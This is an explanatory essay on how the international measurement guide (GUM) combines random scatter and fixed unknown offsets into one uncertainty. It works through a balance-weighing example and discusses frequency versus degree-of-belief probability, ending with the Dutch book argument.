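# Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in measurement guides, and probability as degree of belief

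## Random errors, fixed unknown errors and two meanings of probability

Measurement uncertainty is the doubt that remains about a quantity after someone has measured it. Laboratories state that doubt as a number beside the result, because without it nobody can tell whether two measured masses really differ or whether a machined part meets its specification. In metrology, the science of measurement, the international rules for calculating this number are in the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), which first appeared in 1993. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), made up of eight international organisations, now maintains it. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) is the 1995 printing of the GUM with minor corrections.

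A measurement can be wrong because the readings scatter or because the instrument is off by a fixed amount that nobody knows exactly. The GUM's rule is to express both as standard deviations and combine them into one figure. This seems odd, since a standard deviation measures how widely things vary, and a fixed amount does not vary. Whether the rule makes sense depends on what "probability" can be taken to mean.

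### Ten readings on one balance

Suppose a laboratory weighs an object of about 100 g ten times on one balance. In milligrams above 100 g, the readings are 2.4, 3.1, 2.1, 1.4, 2.6, 2.4, 3.4, 1.7, 2.7 and 2.2. Their average is 2.4 mg. To get the standard deviation, take each reading's distance from the average, square it, add up the squares, divide by one less than the number of readings, and take the square root. Here the squares add up to 3.24; a ninth of that is 0.36, and the root is 0.6 mg. (The figure before the root, 0.36, is the variance. Variances are useful because those of independent errors simply add.)

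The balance also has an offset, meaning that it reads high or low by the same amount every time. The laboratory knows only, say from the maker's specification, that the offset lies between −1 mg and +1 mg.

Taking more readings reduces the scatter in the average but leaves the offset unchanged. If *m* is the object's true mass, *δ* the offset and *ε* the scatter, which takes a new value each time, then every reading is *m* + *δ* + *ε*, and the average of *n* readings is *m* + *δ* + (the average of the *n* values of *ε*). If each *ε* has standard deviation *σ* and they are independent, their sum has variance *nσ*². Dividing the sum by *n* divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *σ*²/*n*, a standard deviation of *σ*/√*n*. With *σ* at 0.6 mg, that gives 0.19 mg for ten readings, 0.06 mg for a hundred and 0.006 mg for ten thousand. The offset *δ* is the same in the average as in each reading,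 so after ten thousand weighings the laboratory has a very precise estimate of *m* + *δ*, but *m* itself may still be up to a milligram away. JCGM work through a case in which the instrument also has an unknown scale factor, and again find that only the scatter term has *n* in its denominator.

Even the scatter shrinks according to the formula only if the values of *ε* are independent. If the room warms slowly during the morning, neighbouring readings drift together, and averaging reduces the scatter less than the formula predicts. As a check, JCGM suggest comparing the average of the first half of the readings with that of the second.

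### Errors, and reasons for not knowing

The measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine, here the mass of the object. Its definition must be detailed enough for the required accuracy. In JCGM's example, someone measuring a one-metre steel bar to the nearest micrometre has to specify the temperature, because steel expands with heat, but this isn't necessary when measuring to the nearest millimetre.

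An error is the result minus the true value. It is a single number, and normally nobody knows it. Suppose the object's true mass is 2.0 mg above 100 g and the balance's offset is +0.5 mg. The laboratory's average of 2.4 mg above 100 g is then in error by 0.4 mg. JCGM split such an error by imagining endless repetition over a short time with the same procedure, observer, instrument and place. Here, the average of those endless repetitions would be 2.5 mg above 100 g. The systematic error is this average minus the true value, +0.5 mg, and the random error is the actual result minus this average, −0.1 mg. Together they make up the 0.4 mg error. No one in the laboratory can do this calculation, because it requires the true value.

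The laboratory corrects for what it knows about a systematic error. If a calibration had shown the balance reading 5 mg high, the staff would subtract 5 mg. They cannot correct for the ±1 mg because they do not know whether the balance reads high or low.

Uncertainty, in JCGM's definition, characterises the spread of the values "that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand". It describes which values someone with given information can rule out, whereas an error belongs to a single result. A result can have a large uncertainty and almost no error. For example, if an offset of +0.1 mg and a random error of −0.1 mg cancelled, the laboratory would have no way of noticing, and it would be wrong to state a smaller uncertainty because they cancelled.

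Uncertainties can also be classified as aleatory or epistemic. TU Delft's textbook page *Uncertainty Classification* traces "aleatory" to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Aleatory uncertainty is due to variation that people treat as random. Epistemic uncertainty is due to missing knowledge of something that has a definite value. In an example from a lecture by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the number of times a safety valve will operate before it fails is an aleatory matter, and the true value of its failure rate is an epistemic one. In the laboratory, the scatter in the next reading is aleatory and the offset is epistemic.

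The terms "random" and "systematic" classify errors by what happens to them when someone repeats the measurement, while "aleatory" and "epistemic" classify reasons for not knowing. In the balance example, random corresponds to aleatory and systematic to epistemic, but only until the ten readings have been taken. The random error in their average is then fixed at −0.1 mg, and the laboratory is ignorant of it in the same way that it is ignorant of the offset. The error is still random, but the uncertainty about it has become epistemic. *On the Treatment of Uncertainties and Probabilities in Engineering Decision Analysis* also makes the point that uncertainties may change type with time.

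Even the 0.6 mg involves some missing knowledge, because ten readings give only an estimate of the balance's long-run scatter. By JCGM's calculation, a standard deviation from ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24 percent.

### Where the line falls

The offset is fixed for the laboratory because the laboratory owns one balance and keeps using it. At the factory things look different. Each balance that leaves the line has its own offset, and the quality inspector who checks hundreds of them sees offsets that scatter much as readings do. Suppose they average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5 mg. If the laboratory borrowed ten balances and weighed the object once on each, every reading would carry a fresh offset as well as fresh scatter. The variance of a single reading would be 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, and the average of the ten would have a standard deviation of 0.25 mg, offsets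 included. Nothing about any of the balances has changed. What changed is the thing being repeated. (If the factory sets all its balances 0.3 mg high, that shared part survives any number of borrowed balances, and only a comparison with some other make would bring it out.)

A fixed error can also be turned into a random one on a single instrument. If part of the offset comes from setting the zero, that part stays fixed all day when a technician sets the zero once in the morning, but varies randomly when the technician resets it before every reading. JCGM recommend resetting before every reading wherever zeroing is part of the procedure.

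A random error in one measurement can also become a systematic error in later ones. Suppose the object is a reference weight, and the laboratory prints the average of its readings on a certificate. The random error of −0.1 mg in that average then affects every later check of a balance against the weight by the same amount. The JCGM declines to label components of uncertainty as random or systematic because the label would depend on how the next person uses the number.

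In *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), the structural reliability specialists Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees no such possibility. The classification therefore depends partly on the modeller's plans and means. In *Structural and System Reliability*, Der Kiureghian gives the example of wind on a building. An engineer who has only a record of measured wind speeds will treat the wind as aleatory. If the engineer has a physical model that predicts wind speed from atmospheric conditions, part of the same uncertainty becomes epistemic. According to *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021), it is usually natural to call a coin flip aleatory, but flipping a coin of unknown bias involves both kinds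 of uncertainty.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still think the distinction is worth drawing within a given model, because it shows which uncertainties further work could reduce. They put more weight on the fact that a shared unknown makes otherwise independent events dependent. Suppose the laboratory uses the balance to weigh ten different objects once each and adds up the masses. The scatter partly cancels, and its contribution to the total has a standard deviation of √10 × 0.6, or 1.9 mg. The offset enters ten times with the same sign and can contribute as much as 10 mg. Treating the offset as a fresh random draw for each object would badly understate the uncertainty of the total.

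Other engineers treat the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty as a feature of the world. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, call aleatory uncertainty a property of the structure under study that no amount of data can reduce, and say that epistemic uncertainty "belongs to the observer". *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) similarly defines aleatory uncertainty as whatever would remain under perfect knowledge, so more data may make the estimate of a distribution more precise but will not reduce the variability.

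Li and colleagues also use the example of wind on a building. They count the wind as aleatory and hold that only its statistics could become better known, yet Der Kiureghian's weather model reduces the uncertainty about the same wind. It seems that "irreducible" here means irreducible with the models that a structural engineer would normally use, which is close to what Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen said. Radioactive decay is a better candidate for strict randomness. No physicist knows of any measurement that would reveal when a particular atom will decay, and a laboratory that counts decays has this kind of scatter in its data. The scatter in a balance's readings is different. JCGM assume that repeated readings differ because conditions that affect the result, such as draughts, vibration and temperature, do not stay completely constant. With enough sensors, the laboratory could presumably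 predict part of its 0.6 mg of scatter. It has a good reason to treat the scatter as random, since tracking down the causes would cost more than averaging the readings, but that reason concerns the laboratory's circumstances rather than the nature of the scatter.

### Long-run frequency and degree of belief

Probability has two meanings, which only roughly match these distinctions. On the frequency reading, the probability of an event is the value that *k*/*n* approaches as *n* grows, where *k* is the number of times the event occurs in *n* independent trials. If the balance's readings follow a normal distribution, about 16 percent of them will lie more than 0.6 mg above the long-run average. That percentage is a property of the balance and its surroundings, and anyone can check it by taking enough readings.

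On the other reading, a probability is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person with given information believes something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. JCGM explains this with a bet. A person can choose between a small prize if an event happens and the same prize if it does not. A rational person who is indifferent between the two offers has a degree of belief of 0.5 in the event. This definition does not require repeated trials, so a technician can be indifferent between a prize if a balance's offset is positive and the same prize if it is negative, even though the offset has been one or the other since the balance left the factory.

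In *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), the philosopher Ian Hacking argues that the modern concept of probability took shape around 1660 and had two meanings from the start. Aleatory probability concerns chance events, while epistemological probability measures how uncertain someone is. According to the Shells and Pebbles essay *On Hacking's Emergence of Probability* (2016), the book grew out of dissatisfaction with how seldom writers kept the two apart. In 1662 John Graunt used frequencies in London's records of deaths to draw statistical conclusions. Three years later the young Leibniz, who did not yet know the new mathematics of games of chance, proposed grading degrees of legal proof between 0 and 1, where each proof concerns a single, unrepeatable case. The historian of science Lorraine Daston observes that people, including specialists, still confuse the two meanings. In her example,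 a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow may describe how often rain follows weather like today's, or how far the present evidence supports rain on that particular day.

The two kinds of uncertainty and the two meanings of probability are separate distinctions, although they share vocabulary. Probability as degree of belief can apply to both the next reading and the fixed offset, while probability as frequency can apply only where something varies.

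### Why the offset is a problem

Over repeated weighings on the laboratory's balance, the event "the offset is greater than 0.5 mg" occurs either every time or never. Its frequency is therefore 1 or 0, and the laboratory does not know which. These frequencies give no spread of probability between −1 mg and +1 mg. The standard deviation can only be zero, which would absurdly imply that the laboratory has no doubt about the offset. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ulkumen, 2011) reviews research on judgement and lists the marks of purely epistemic uncertainty, all of which are present here: a single case, a statement that is simply true or false, confidence in one's own knowledge as the natural measure, and missing information as the cause.

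A defender of frequencies can treat the laboratory's balance as one draw from the factory's output, where offsets do vary. This works when the records exist. But the laboratory in the example has only the bounds, and even with the records it would have to choose a population: all balances of this model, those from the same year, or those that have since stood in a damp room. Each may give a different frequency. Some offsets have no population at all. JCGM describe a procedure that requires the user to calculate one input from a power series, a sum of infinitely many terms, whose later terms are known only roughly. The resulting error is the same for every user and instrument, so repeating the procedure cannot sample it. JCGM concede that, on a strict frequency reading, the uncertainty of this error cannot be included in the uncertainty of the result.

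If probability is a degree of belief, the laboratory can assign one to its fixed offset. Der Kiureghian gives the example of an engineer who needs to know the depth of the bedrock under a building site but cannot afford a borehole. The depth is a definite number that a borehole would reveal. Without one, the engineer estimates the depth from nearby boreholes and the travel time of shock waves, and may assign a probability to the rock lying between 20 and 25 m down. That probability, in Der Kiureghian's words, "is the property of the engineer who assigns it". The laboratory could treat its offset the same way, with a better calibration in place of the borehole. Unlike the 16 percent for the scatter, the resulting figure would depend on what the laboratory knows.

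*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) notes that some authors would keep probability for aleatory uncertainty and describe epistemic uncertainty by other means, but it sides with the majority, who use probability for both. The subtitle of *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (2025) still calls the matter "a philosophical conundrum".

If the offset has no distribution, an honest report from the laboratory has to give two separate figures, a standard deviation of 0.19 mg for the scatter of the average and a bound of ±1 mg for the offset. The frequency theory of probability gives no rule for combining them into one number. Before the GUM, many laboratories reported the two separately or combined them with special formulas, often designed to err on the side of overstating the uncertainty.

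## How the international guide combines every source of uncertainty

In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), the highest authority in metrology, asked its bureau, the BIPM, to address the lack of agreement on how to express uncertainty. The BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 national metrology laboratories, and 21 had replied by early 1979, according to the JCGM. Almost all wanted an accepted procedure that gave a single total uncertainty, but they did not agree on the procedure. In October 1980 experts from 11 national standards laboratories met and wrote the five short paragraphs of Recommendation INC-1. The CIPM approved it in 1981, and in 1986 asked everyone taking part in its international comparisons to state one combined uncertainty as a single standard deviation. A working group under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) expanded the recommendation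 into the GUM, published in 1993.

Recommendation INC-1 (1980) divides the components of an uncertainty into category A, evaluated by statistical methods, and category B, evaluated by other means. Components in category A have estimated variances. For category B, INC-1 calls for figures that approximate the corresponding variances, "the existence of which is assumed", and allows laboratories to treat these figures like variances and add them to the rest. A fixed offset has zero variance when probability is counted as frequency, so INC-1 must assume another kind of variance. It does not explain what kind, but the GUM later did.

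The 1993 text, in its 2008 printing, is still in force. In 2017, according to JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the committee extended the name GUM to a suite of documents. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) call the original the "legacy GUM" and record that ISO's delegate counted 747 ISO standards that refer to the series. BIPM's online list, *GUM*, contains the original text, its amendment and four companions. GUM-5 and GUM-6 completed the suite as it stood at the end of 2026. ILAC, the international body for laboratory accreditation, announced the publication of GUM-6, and GUM-5 came out on 29 July 2026 as ISO's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2026).

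| Document | Subject | Year |
|---|---|---|
| JCGM 100 | The original GUM | 2008 |
| JCGM 100, Amendment 1 | Nonlinear measurement models | 2026 |
| JCGM 101 | Supplement 1: combining whole distributions by computer simulation | 2008 |
| JCGM 102 | Supplement 2: several measurands at once | 2011 |
| JCGM 106 | Deciding whether an item meets its specification | 2012 |
| GUM-1 | Introduction | 2023 |
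| GUM-5 | Examples | 2026 |
| GUM-6 | Developing and using measurement models | 2020 |

As of January 2026, GUM-7, a successor to Supplement 1, was still a draft, and JCGM's two working groups had failed to agree on a new definition of measurement uncertainty.

### Type A and Type B

A Type A evaluation finds a standard uncertainty, which is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation, by statistical analysis of a series of observations. A Type B evaluation finds it by any other means, such as taking a figure from a certificate, a maker's specification or a handbook, or using experienced judgement. Laboratories had previously classed components of uncertainty as random or systematic, and the experts of 1980 warned that the new categories do not simply correspond to the old. With the balance, for example, either type of evaluation can be used for the scatter or the offset.

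| What the laboratory does not know | Type A evaluation | Type B evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The scatter in a reading (aleatory) | Take ten readings and calculate their standard deviation | Take one reading and use a figure for the scatter of similar balances |
| The offset (epistemic) | Weigh a reference weight ten times and average the differences | Use the maker's bounds of ±1 mg |

The table's rows classify each uncertainty by why the laboratory is in doubt (aleatory or epistemic), and its columns by where the laboratory got the figure for that uncertainty (Type A or Type B).

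The labels "random" and "systematic" were unsatisfactory because they change with the next use of the number. A label based on the method of evaluation can also change when a figure passes between laboratories, although it seems firmer because a laboratory can write down what it did and the record stays true. When one laboratory finds an uncertainty of 0.19 mg from ten readings, the evaluation is Type A. If it prints that figure on a certificate, the laboratory that buys the weight reads it off a document, and JCGM discuss such figures under Type B. They add that the buyer need not know how the figure arose, since the calculation treats all standard uncertainties in the same way. They describe the two types as labels "for convenience of discussion only", with no difference in nature behind them.

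JCGM also suggest that laboratories use Type B evaluations to save time and money. A laboratory with unlimited time and money could investigate every cause of uncertainty statistically, using many makes of instrument, different methods and different approximations in its theory, and would then need only Type A evaluations. This is plausible for the offset, which the laboratory could sample by borrowing balances, but less plausible for an error in the theory itself. Someone can calculate a result with five different approximations and take the standard deviation of the answers, but those are the approximations somebody thought of, and there is no reason to treat them as a random sample.

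### From a model to a combined standard uncertainty

The procedure starts with a measurement model, an equation that gives the measurand in terms of the quantities it depends on. For the balance it is *m* = *r* − *δ*, where *m* is the object's mass, *r* the average that the readings estimate, and *δ* the offset. JCGM says the model should include every quantity that could contribute significantly to the uncertainty, including corrections, even those whose best estimate is zero.

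The laboratory then enters its best estimate of each quantity into the model. The best estimate of the offset is zero, the midpoint of its bounds, so the result stays at 2.4 mg above 100 g. If a calibration had supplied a correction, the laboratory would use the uncertainty of that correction instead of the ±1 mg. JCGM advise against stating a wider uncertainty instead of correcting a known error. They also warn that a small uncertainty does not guarantee a small error. An effect that nobody has recognised cannot appear in the model, so it adds to the error of the result without adding to the stated uncertainty.

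Each estimate needs a standard uncertainty. The Type A value for the average is the 0.19 mg found earlier. For Type B evaluations, the calculation depends on how the source states its information. In JCGM's examples, a certificate for a one-kilogram weight gives an uncertainty of 240 µg "at the three standard deviation level", so the standard uncertainty is 80 µg. Another certificate gives an uncertainty of 129 µΩ for a resistor at a 99 percent level of confidence. A normal distribution has 99 percent of its probability within 2.58 standard deviations of its centre, so dividing by 2.58 gives a standard uncertainty of 50 µΩ. A machinist thinks there is an even chance that a part is between 10.07 and 10.15 mm long. Half the width of that interval is 0.04 mm, and multiplying by 1.48, again assuming a normal distribution, gives a standard uncertainty of 0.06 mm.

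The maker of the balance has supplied only bounds. When someone has no specific knowledge about where a quantity lies between two bounds, the JCGM prescribes a rectangular distribution, which gives equal probability to equal lengths between the bounds and none outside them. If the bounds are −*a* and +*a*, the distribution has a width of 2*a* and a constant height of 1/(2*a*), because the area under it must be 1. The mean is zero by symmetry, so the variance is the average of *x*², which is the integral of *x*²/(2*a*) from −*a* to +*a*. The integral of *x*² is 2*a*³/3, and dividing by 2*a* gives *a*²/3. The standard uncertainty is therefore *a*/√3, which is 0.58 mg when *a* is 1 mg.

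JCGM allow other distributions when there is reason to think values near the bounds are less likely than values near the middle. A triangular distribution gives a standard uncertainty of *a*/√6, or 0.41 mg. A normal distribution with its bounds at three standard deviations gives *a*/3, or 0.33 mg. JCGM find the variances of the rectangular, triangular and normal distributions "surprisingly similar" given how different the information behind them is, but the largest is three times the smallest. Imprecision in the bounds has a smaller effect. If the half-width of the rectangle is uncertain by up to 30 percent either way, JCGM calculate that the standard uncertainty grows by less than 5 percent.

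An analyst can also count an effect twice. If a technician resets the zero before every reading, the scatter of the readings already includes the variation in zero-setting. Only the part of the offset that does not show up in the scatter should then get its own Type B figure.

The next step combines the figures. Take a model with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the amounts by which the result changes per unit change in each. For small deviations, the deviation of the result is *c*₁ times the deviation of *x*₁ plus *c*₂ times the deviation of *x*₂. Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term. Averaging over the distributions turns the squares into variances and the product of the two deviations into a covariance, which measures how far the inputs err together. The combined variance is then

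*u*² = *c*₁²*u*₁² + *c*₂²*u*₂² + 2*c*₁*c*₂*r*₁₂*u*₁*u*₂

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the standard uncertainties and *r*₁₂ is the correlation coefficient, between −1 and +1. With more inputs there are more terms of the same two kinds. JCGM call this the law of propagation of uncertainty, and the square root of the total is the combined standard uncertainty. The algebra is the same whether the distributions describe frequencies or beliefs.

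For the balance, *c* is +1 for the average and −1 for the offset, and squaring removes the sign. The scatter and the offset are independent, so the cross term is zero. The variances, 0.036 and 0.333, add to 0.369, which gives a combined standard uncertainty of 0.61 mg. The offset accounts for nine tenths of the variance. Taking a hundred readings instead of ten would reduce the combined uncertainty only to 0.58 mg, so a calibration would be a better use of the staff's time.

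The cross term matters more than this example suggests. JCGM describes ten resistors of 1,000 Ω that a laboratory has calibrated against the same standard, whose standard uncertainty is 0.1 Ω. If the resistors are connected in series, adding their variances as if they were independent gives a standard uncertainty of 0.32 Ω for the total. The correct figure is 1 Ω, because any error in the standard affects all ten values with the same sign. The same problem arises when someone weighs ten objects once each on the balance and adds up the masses. The standard uncertainty of the total is 6.1 mg because the weighings share one offset, whereas it would be 2.6 mg if the offsets were independent. JCGM is right that nobody needs to classify components as random or systematic in order to combine them, but the person doing the sum still has to know which errors the inputs share, which is most of what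 the word "systematic" used to convey.

### Intervals, and what remains of frequencies

Many users want an interval that very probably contains the measurand, so the laboratory multiplies the combined standard uncertainty by a stated factor, usually between 2 and 3, to get the expanded uncertainty. With a factor of 2, it reports 2.4 ± 1.22 mg above 100 g.

JCGM associate the factor 2 with a level of confidence of about 95 percent, under certain conditions. The result should depend on a fair number of inputs that contribute comparable amounts, because the sum of many independent contributions tends towards a normal distribution, whatever their individual shapes. The balance example does not meet this condition, because one rectangular contribution is much larger than the rest. Combining the rectangular and normal distributions exactly, as JCGM suggest for such cases, gives the interval ±1.22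 mg a probability of nearly 99 percent, and ±1.06 mg would be enough for 95 percent.

The mismatch is clearest when the rectangular component is the only one. Doubling the standard uncertainty, *a*/√3, gives 1.15*a*, so a laboratory that is certain its error is no more than 1 mg, and has no other uncertainty, would report ±1.15 mg. JCGM acknowledge that an expanded uncertainty can extend beyond the bounds, expect this to be rare, and leave such cases to be treated individually. The standard uncertainty is correct for the distribution the laboratory assumed, but the factor of 2 is too large for a rectangular distribution alone, because 1.65 standard deviations already contain 95 percent of the probability and 1.73 contain all of it.

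A more careful choice of factor allows for how well the laboratory knows its standard deviations, and here the GUM returns to treating probability as frequency. Ten readings have nine degrees of freedom. If the scatter were the only uncertainty, the 95 percent factor would be 2.26, compared with 1.96 for a known standard deviation, and the interval would be ±0.43 mg. If the laboratory repeatedly took sets of ten normally distributed readings and calculated an interval this way from each set, 95 percent of the intervals would contain the long-run average.

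For a sum of components, JCGM use the Welch-Satterthwaite formula to find the total's effective degrees of freedom. The formula divides the fourth power of the combined standard uncertainty by the sum of *u*⁴/*ν* over the components, where *u* is each component's contribution and *ν* its degrees of freedom. A Type B component has no readings to count, so JCGM base its *ν* on how far the evaluator trusts its standard uncertainty. They set *ν* to 1/(2*p*²), where *p* is the proportion by which the standard uncertainty may be wrong, and state that *p* is subjective.

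The laboratory's interval depends heavily on this judgement. If the staff treat the 0.58 mg as exact, its degrees of freedom are infinite, the factor is 1.96 and the expanded uncertainty is 1.19 mg. If they think the figure is reliable to 25 percent, it has eight degrees of freedom, the factor is 2.26 and the expanded uncertainty is 1.37 mg. At 50 percent, it has two degrees of freedom, the factor is 4.30 and the expanded uncertainty is 2.6 mg. This last interval extends far beyond the maker's bounds, which can make sense, since staff with that much doubt presumably no longer trust the bounds. The reasoning is odd, though, because the formula describes how a standard deviation would vary from one sample of readings to the next, and the 0.58 mg was not calculated from samples. If a standard deviation summarises someone's belief, it is also unclear what it could be 25 percent wrong about.

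Critics call the GUM a hybrid because it mixes two interpretations of probability. Its main text bases Type A figures on observed frequencies and Type B figures on degrees of belief, and calls both interpretations recognised. It then describes both kinds of distribution as models of "the state of our knowledge". It reserves "confidence interval" for cases in which every component comes from a Type A evaluation, and uses "level of confidence" for the rest. So the 95 percent on a typical certificate is not the share of such intervals that contain the true value. It is not purely a degree of belief either, because part of the calculation comes from the theory of repeated sampling. JCGM later tried to rewrite the guide in terms of belief throughout, but the attempt failed.

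ISO's three-page amendment, *Uncertainty of measurement* (2026), moves the guide slightly toward treating probability as degree of belief. The law of propagation treats the model as a straight line near the estimates. For models that curve, the 2008 text had extra terms for the uncertainty but none for the estimate. JCGM's committee draft of July 2025 adds the missing terms. Suppose someone measures the side of a square as 10 mm with a standard uncertainty of 1 mm. The simple estimate of the area is 100 mm². The added term is half the second derivative of *x*² times the variance. The second derivative is 2 and the variance is 1 mm², so the term is 1 mm² and the estimate rises to 101 mm².

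On a degree-of-belief reading this is right, because a person who believes the side to be 10 mm, give or take 1 mm, should expect its square to average 101 mm². A statistician who thinks in frequencies would instead subtract 1 mm² from 100 mm² and get 99 mm², because over many repetitions the squares of the measured sides average 1 mm² more than the true area. The difference is usually tiny, but it shows that the two readings of probability can give different answers to the same problem.

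### The reasons for treating all components alike

One of several practical arguments JCGM give for their rule is that an uncertainty should not depend on how someone groups or splits its components. Suppose a laboratory combines random components as the square root of the sum of their squares, but adds systematic ones directly. Two random components of 0.3 and 0.4 mg then make 0.5 mg. If the first comes from a certificate, the laboratory counts it as systematic and the total becomes 0.7 mg, although nothing about the weighing has changed. Under the GUM's rule the total is 0.5 mg either way, as long as the two components are independent.

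This is a good argument against mixing two rules of addition, but it does not show that the one rule must be to add variances. A laboratory that added up the largest possible errors would also get the same total for every grouping. The objection to adding the largest errors is that the result is too large. Ten independent errors, each within ±1 mg, add up to 10 mg only if all ten are at their limits with the same sign. If each has a rectangular distribution, the standard uncertainty of the sum is 1.8 mg.

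The rule also lets a laboratory use the uncertainty of one result directly in calculating the next. This works well with a single certificate but can go wrong with two, because a combined figure doesn't show which errors the results share. Suppose the laboratory calibrates two 100 g weights on the same balance, taking ten readings of each, and reports a standard uncertainty of 0.61 mg for each weight. A customer who puts both on a scale and treats the certificates as independent gets an uncertainty of 0.86 mg for the total. The correct figure is 1.19 mg, because the balance's offset affects both weights equally. For the difference between the weights, the offset cancels and the correct figure is only 0.27 mg. The customer needs more than the 0.61 mg to calculate either figure. JCGM does ask laboratories to provide this information, by listing all components in a detailed report and stating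 covariances when one measurement determines several quantities.

JCGM also argue that a laboratory should state a realistic uncertainty rather than a deliberately large, "safe" one. They point out that nobody can generally tell which direction is safe. If the stated uncertainty is too small, people may trust the result too much, which JCGM say can have disastrous consequences. If it is too large, a factory may buy more expensive instruments than it needs or throw away good products. Exaggeration also builds up along a chain of calibrations. If four laboratories in turn each enlarge their total uncertainty by half before passing it on, the first one's contribution ends up about five times its proper size. Users who want a margin can apply their own factor to a realistic figure, but they cannot remove a margin of unknown size. These arguments support aiming for realism, but they do not show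 whether Type B evaluations achieve it, which is an empirical question.

JCGM conclude that a well-founded Type B evaluation can be more trustworthy than a Type A evaluation, even though Type A figures come from data. A standard deviation estimated from ten readings is itself uncertain by 24 percent. That uncertainty rises to 36 percent for five readings and 76 percent for two, and it is still 10 percent for fifty. These percentages assume independent readings from a normal distribution, and someone has to judge whether that assumption holds.

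In the balance example, the Type B figure is probably not as reliable as the Type A figure. With the bounds held fixed, the three distribution shapes that JCGM consider for the offset give standard uncertainties from 0.33 to 0.58 mg, the smallest 42 percent below the largest. The 24 percent uncertainty in the Type A figure shrinks in a known way as the laboratory takes more readings, but no formula gives the error that a wrong choice of shape may introduce. JCGM advise getting more data when a component known only by its bounds contributes significantly to the uncertainty of the result. Their argument shows that Type A evaluations aren't always superior, but not that any particular Type B figure is sound.

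### The "truly systematic effect"

These practical arguments all depend on the offset having a standard deviation. JCGM address the doubt about that in Annex E, where they report an objection that some effects are "truly systematic" and that their uncertainty needs different treatment. An example is an unknown fixed offset that comes from an imperfection in the principle of a method and is the same in every determination.

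JCGM answers that if people acknowledge that the offset may exist and may be large enough to matter, they must have some knowledge that led them to think so, and they can base a distribution, "however simply constructed", on that knowledge. If probability is a degree of belief, the standard deviation of this distribution can then go into the total like any other. The objectors would accept the first condition, since they raised the possibility of the offset themselves. They would reject the premise that probability is a degree of belief, and the passage contains no further argument to persuade them.

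Elsewhere in the annex, JCGM derive the law of propagation a second time, in terms of errors. They write each estimate as the true value plus an error, and assume that the error has an expected value of zero and some variance. In a short note, they state explicitly that they can treat a systematic error like a random one because probability here means degree of belief.

The balance example shows why the derivation needs the note. Suppose the offset is +0.5 mg. Over repeated weighings its mean is +0.5 mg, which violates the assumption about the expected value, and its variance is zero, so it contributes nothing to the variance. For someone who knows only the bounds and adopts the rectangular distribution, the expected value is zero and the variance is one third mg², as the derivation requires. JCGM concede that without the note their comparison would hold only if every estimate and its uncertainty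 came from Type A evaluations. A laboratory could try to meet that condition by calibrating the balance with repeated weighings of a reference weight, because the random error of the correction would then differ from one calibration to the next. But the reference weight has its own fixed error, so the same problem arises one step up the calibration chain.

JCGM defend degree of belief as an "equally valid" view of probability and describe how a bet can put a number on a person's belief in an event. They then list three advantages: laboratories can carry uncertainties from one result into the next, they can calculate realistic intervals, and they need not classify components. These advantages explain why it would be convenient for beliefs to behave like frequencies, but not why a laboratory's beliefs about an offset should have a variance that adds to the variance of its readings. The bet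 does not explain this either, because it sets a number for only one event at a time. To get a distribution, a person needs numbers for many events at once, for example that the offset is above 0.5 mg, that it is below −0.2 mg, and that it lies between the two. JCGM offer no argument that those numbers must obey the rules of probability.

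## Why degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability

Anyone who gives the offset a probability distribution accepts three rules. No probability is negative. A statement that is certain has probability 1. If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. The GUM's calculation depends on this last rule, called additivity. Averaging over a distribution means weighting each possible value by its probability, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages only because probabilities add. Without additivity, adding the variance of the offset to the variance of the scatter would be unjustified.

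Frequencies are additive because they come from counting. If 20 readings in a hundred fall in one range and 20 in the next, 40 fall in the two together. Degrees of belief need not add up this way. A technician might believe to degree 0.5 that the offset is positive, to degree 0.2 that it is above 0.5 mg, and to degree 0.2 that it is above zero but no more than 0.5 mg, even though the last two sum to only 0.4. Since the 1920s, several writers have tried to show what is wrong with such degrees of belief.

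### A loss whatever the offset is

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (1926), and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in *Foresight* (1937), independently used bets to measure belief. Suppose a ticket pays €100 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the technician believes the statement to degree 0.2, €20 is a fair price, and the technician will either buy or sell the ticket for that amount. A trader who knows the technician's three numbers can propose three deals. The table gives the technician's gain or loss in euros.

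| Deal | Offset above 0.5 mg | Offset above 0, up to 0.5 mg | Offset zero or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "positive" for €50 | +50 | +50 | −50 |
| Sell "above 0.5 mg" for €20 | −80 | +20 | +20 |
| Sell "above 0, up to 0.5 mg" for €20 | +20 | −80 | +20 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The technician loses €10 whatever the offset is. If the two smaller numbers had been 0.3 each, the trader would have reversed all three deals and won the same amount. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets on which one side is certain to lose money. No trader can make one against someone whose numbers follow the rules of probability. Each ticket's average payout, weighted by that person's own probabilities, equals its price, so any set of bets has an average gain of zero. A set that lost money in every case would have a negative average.

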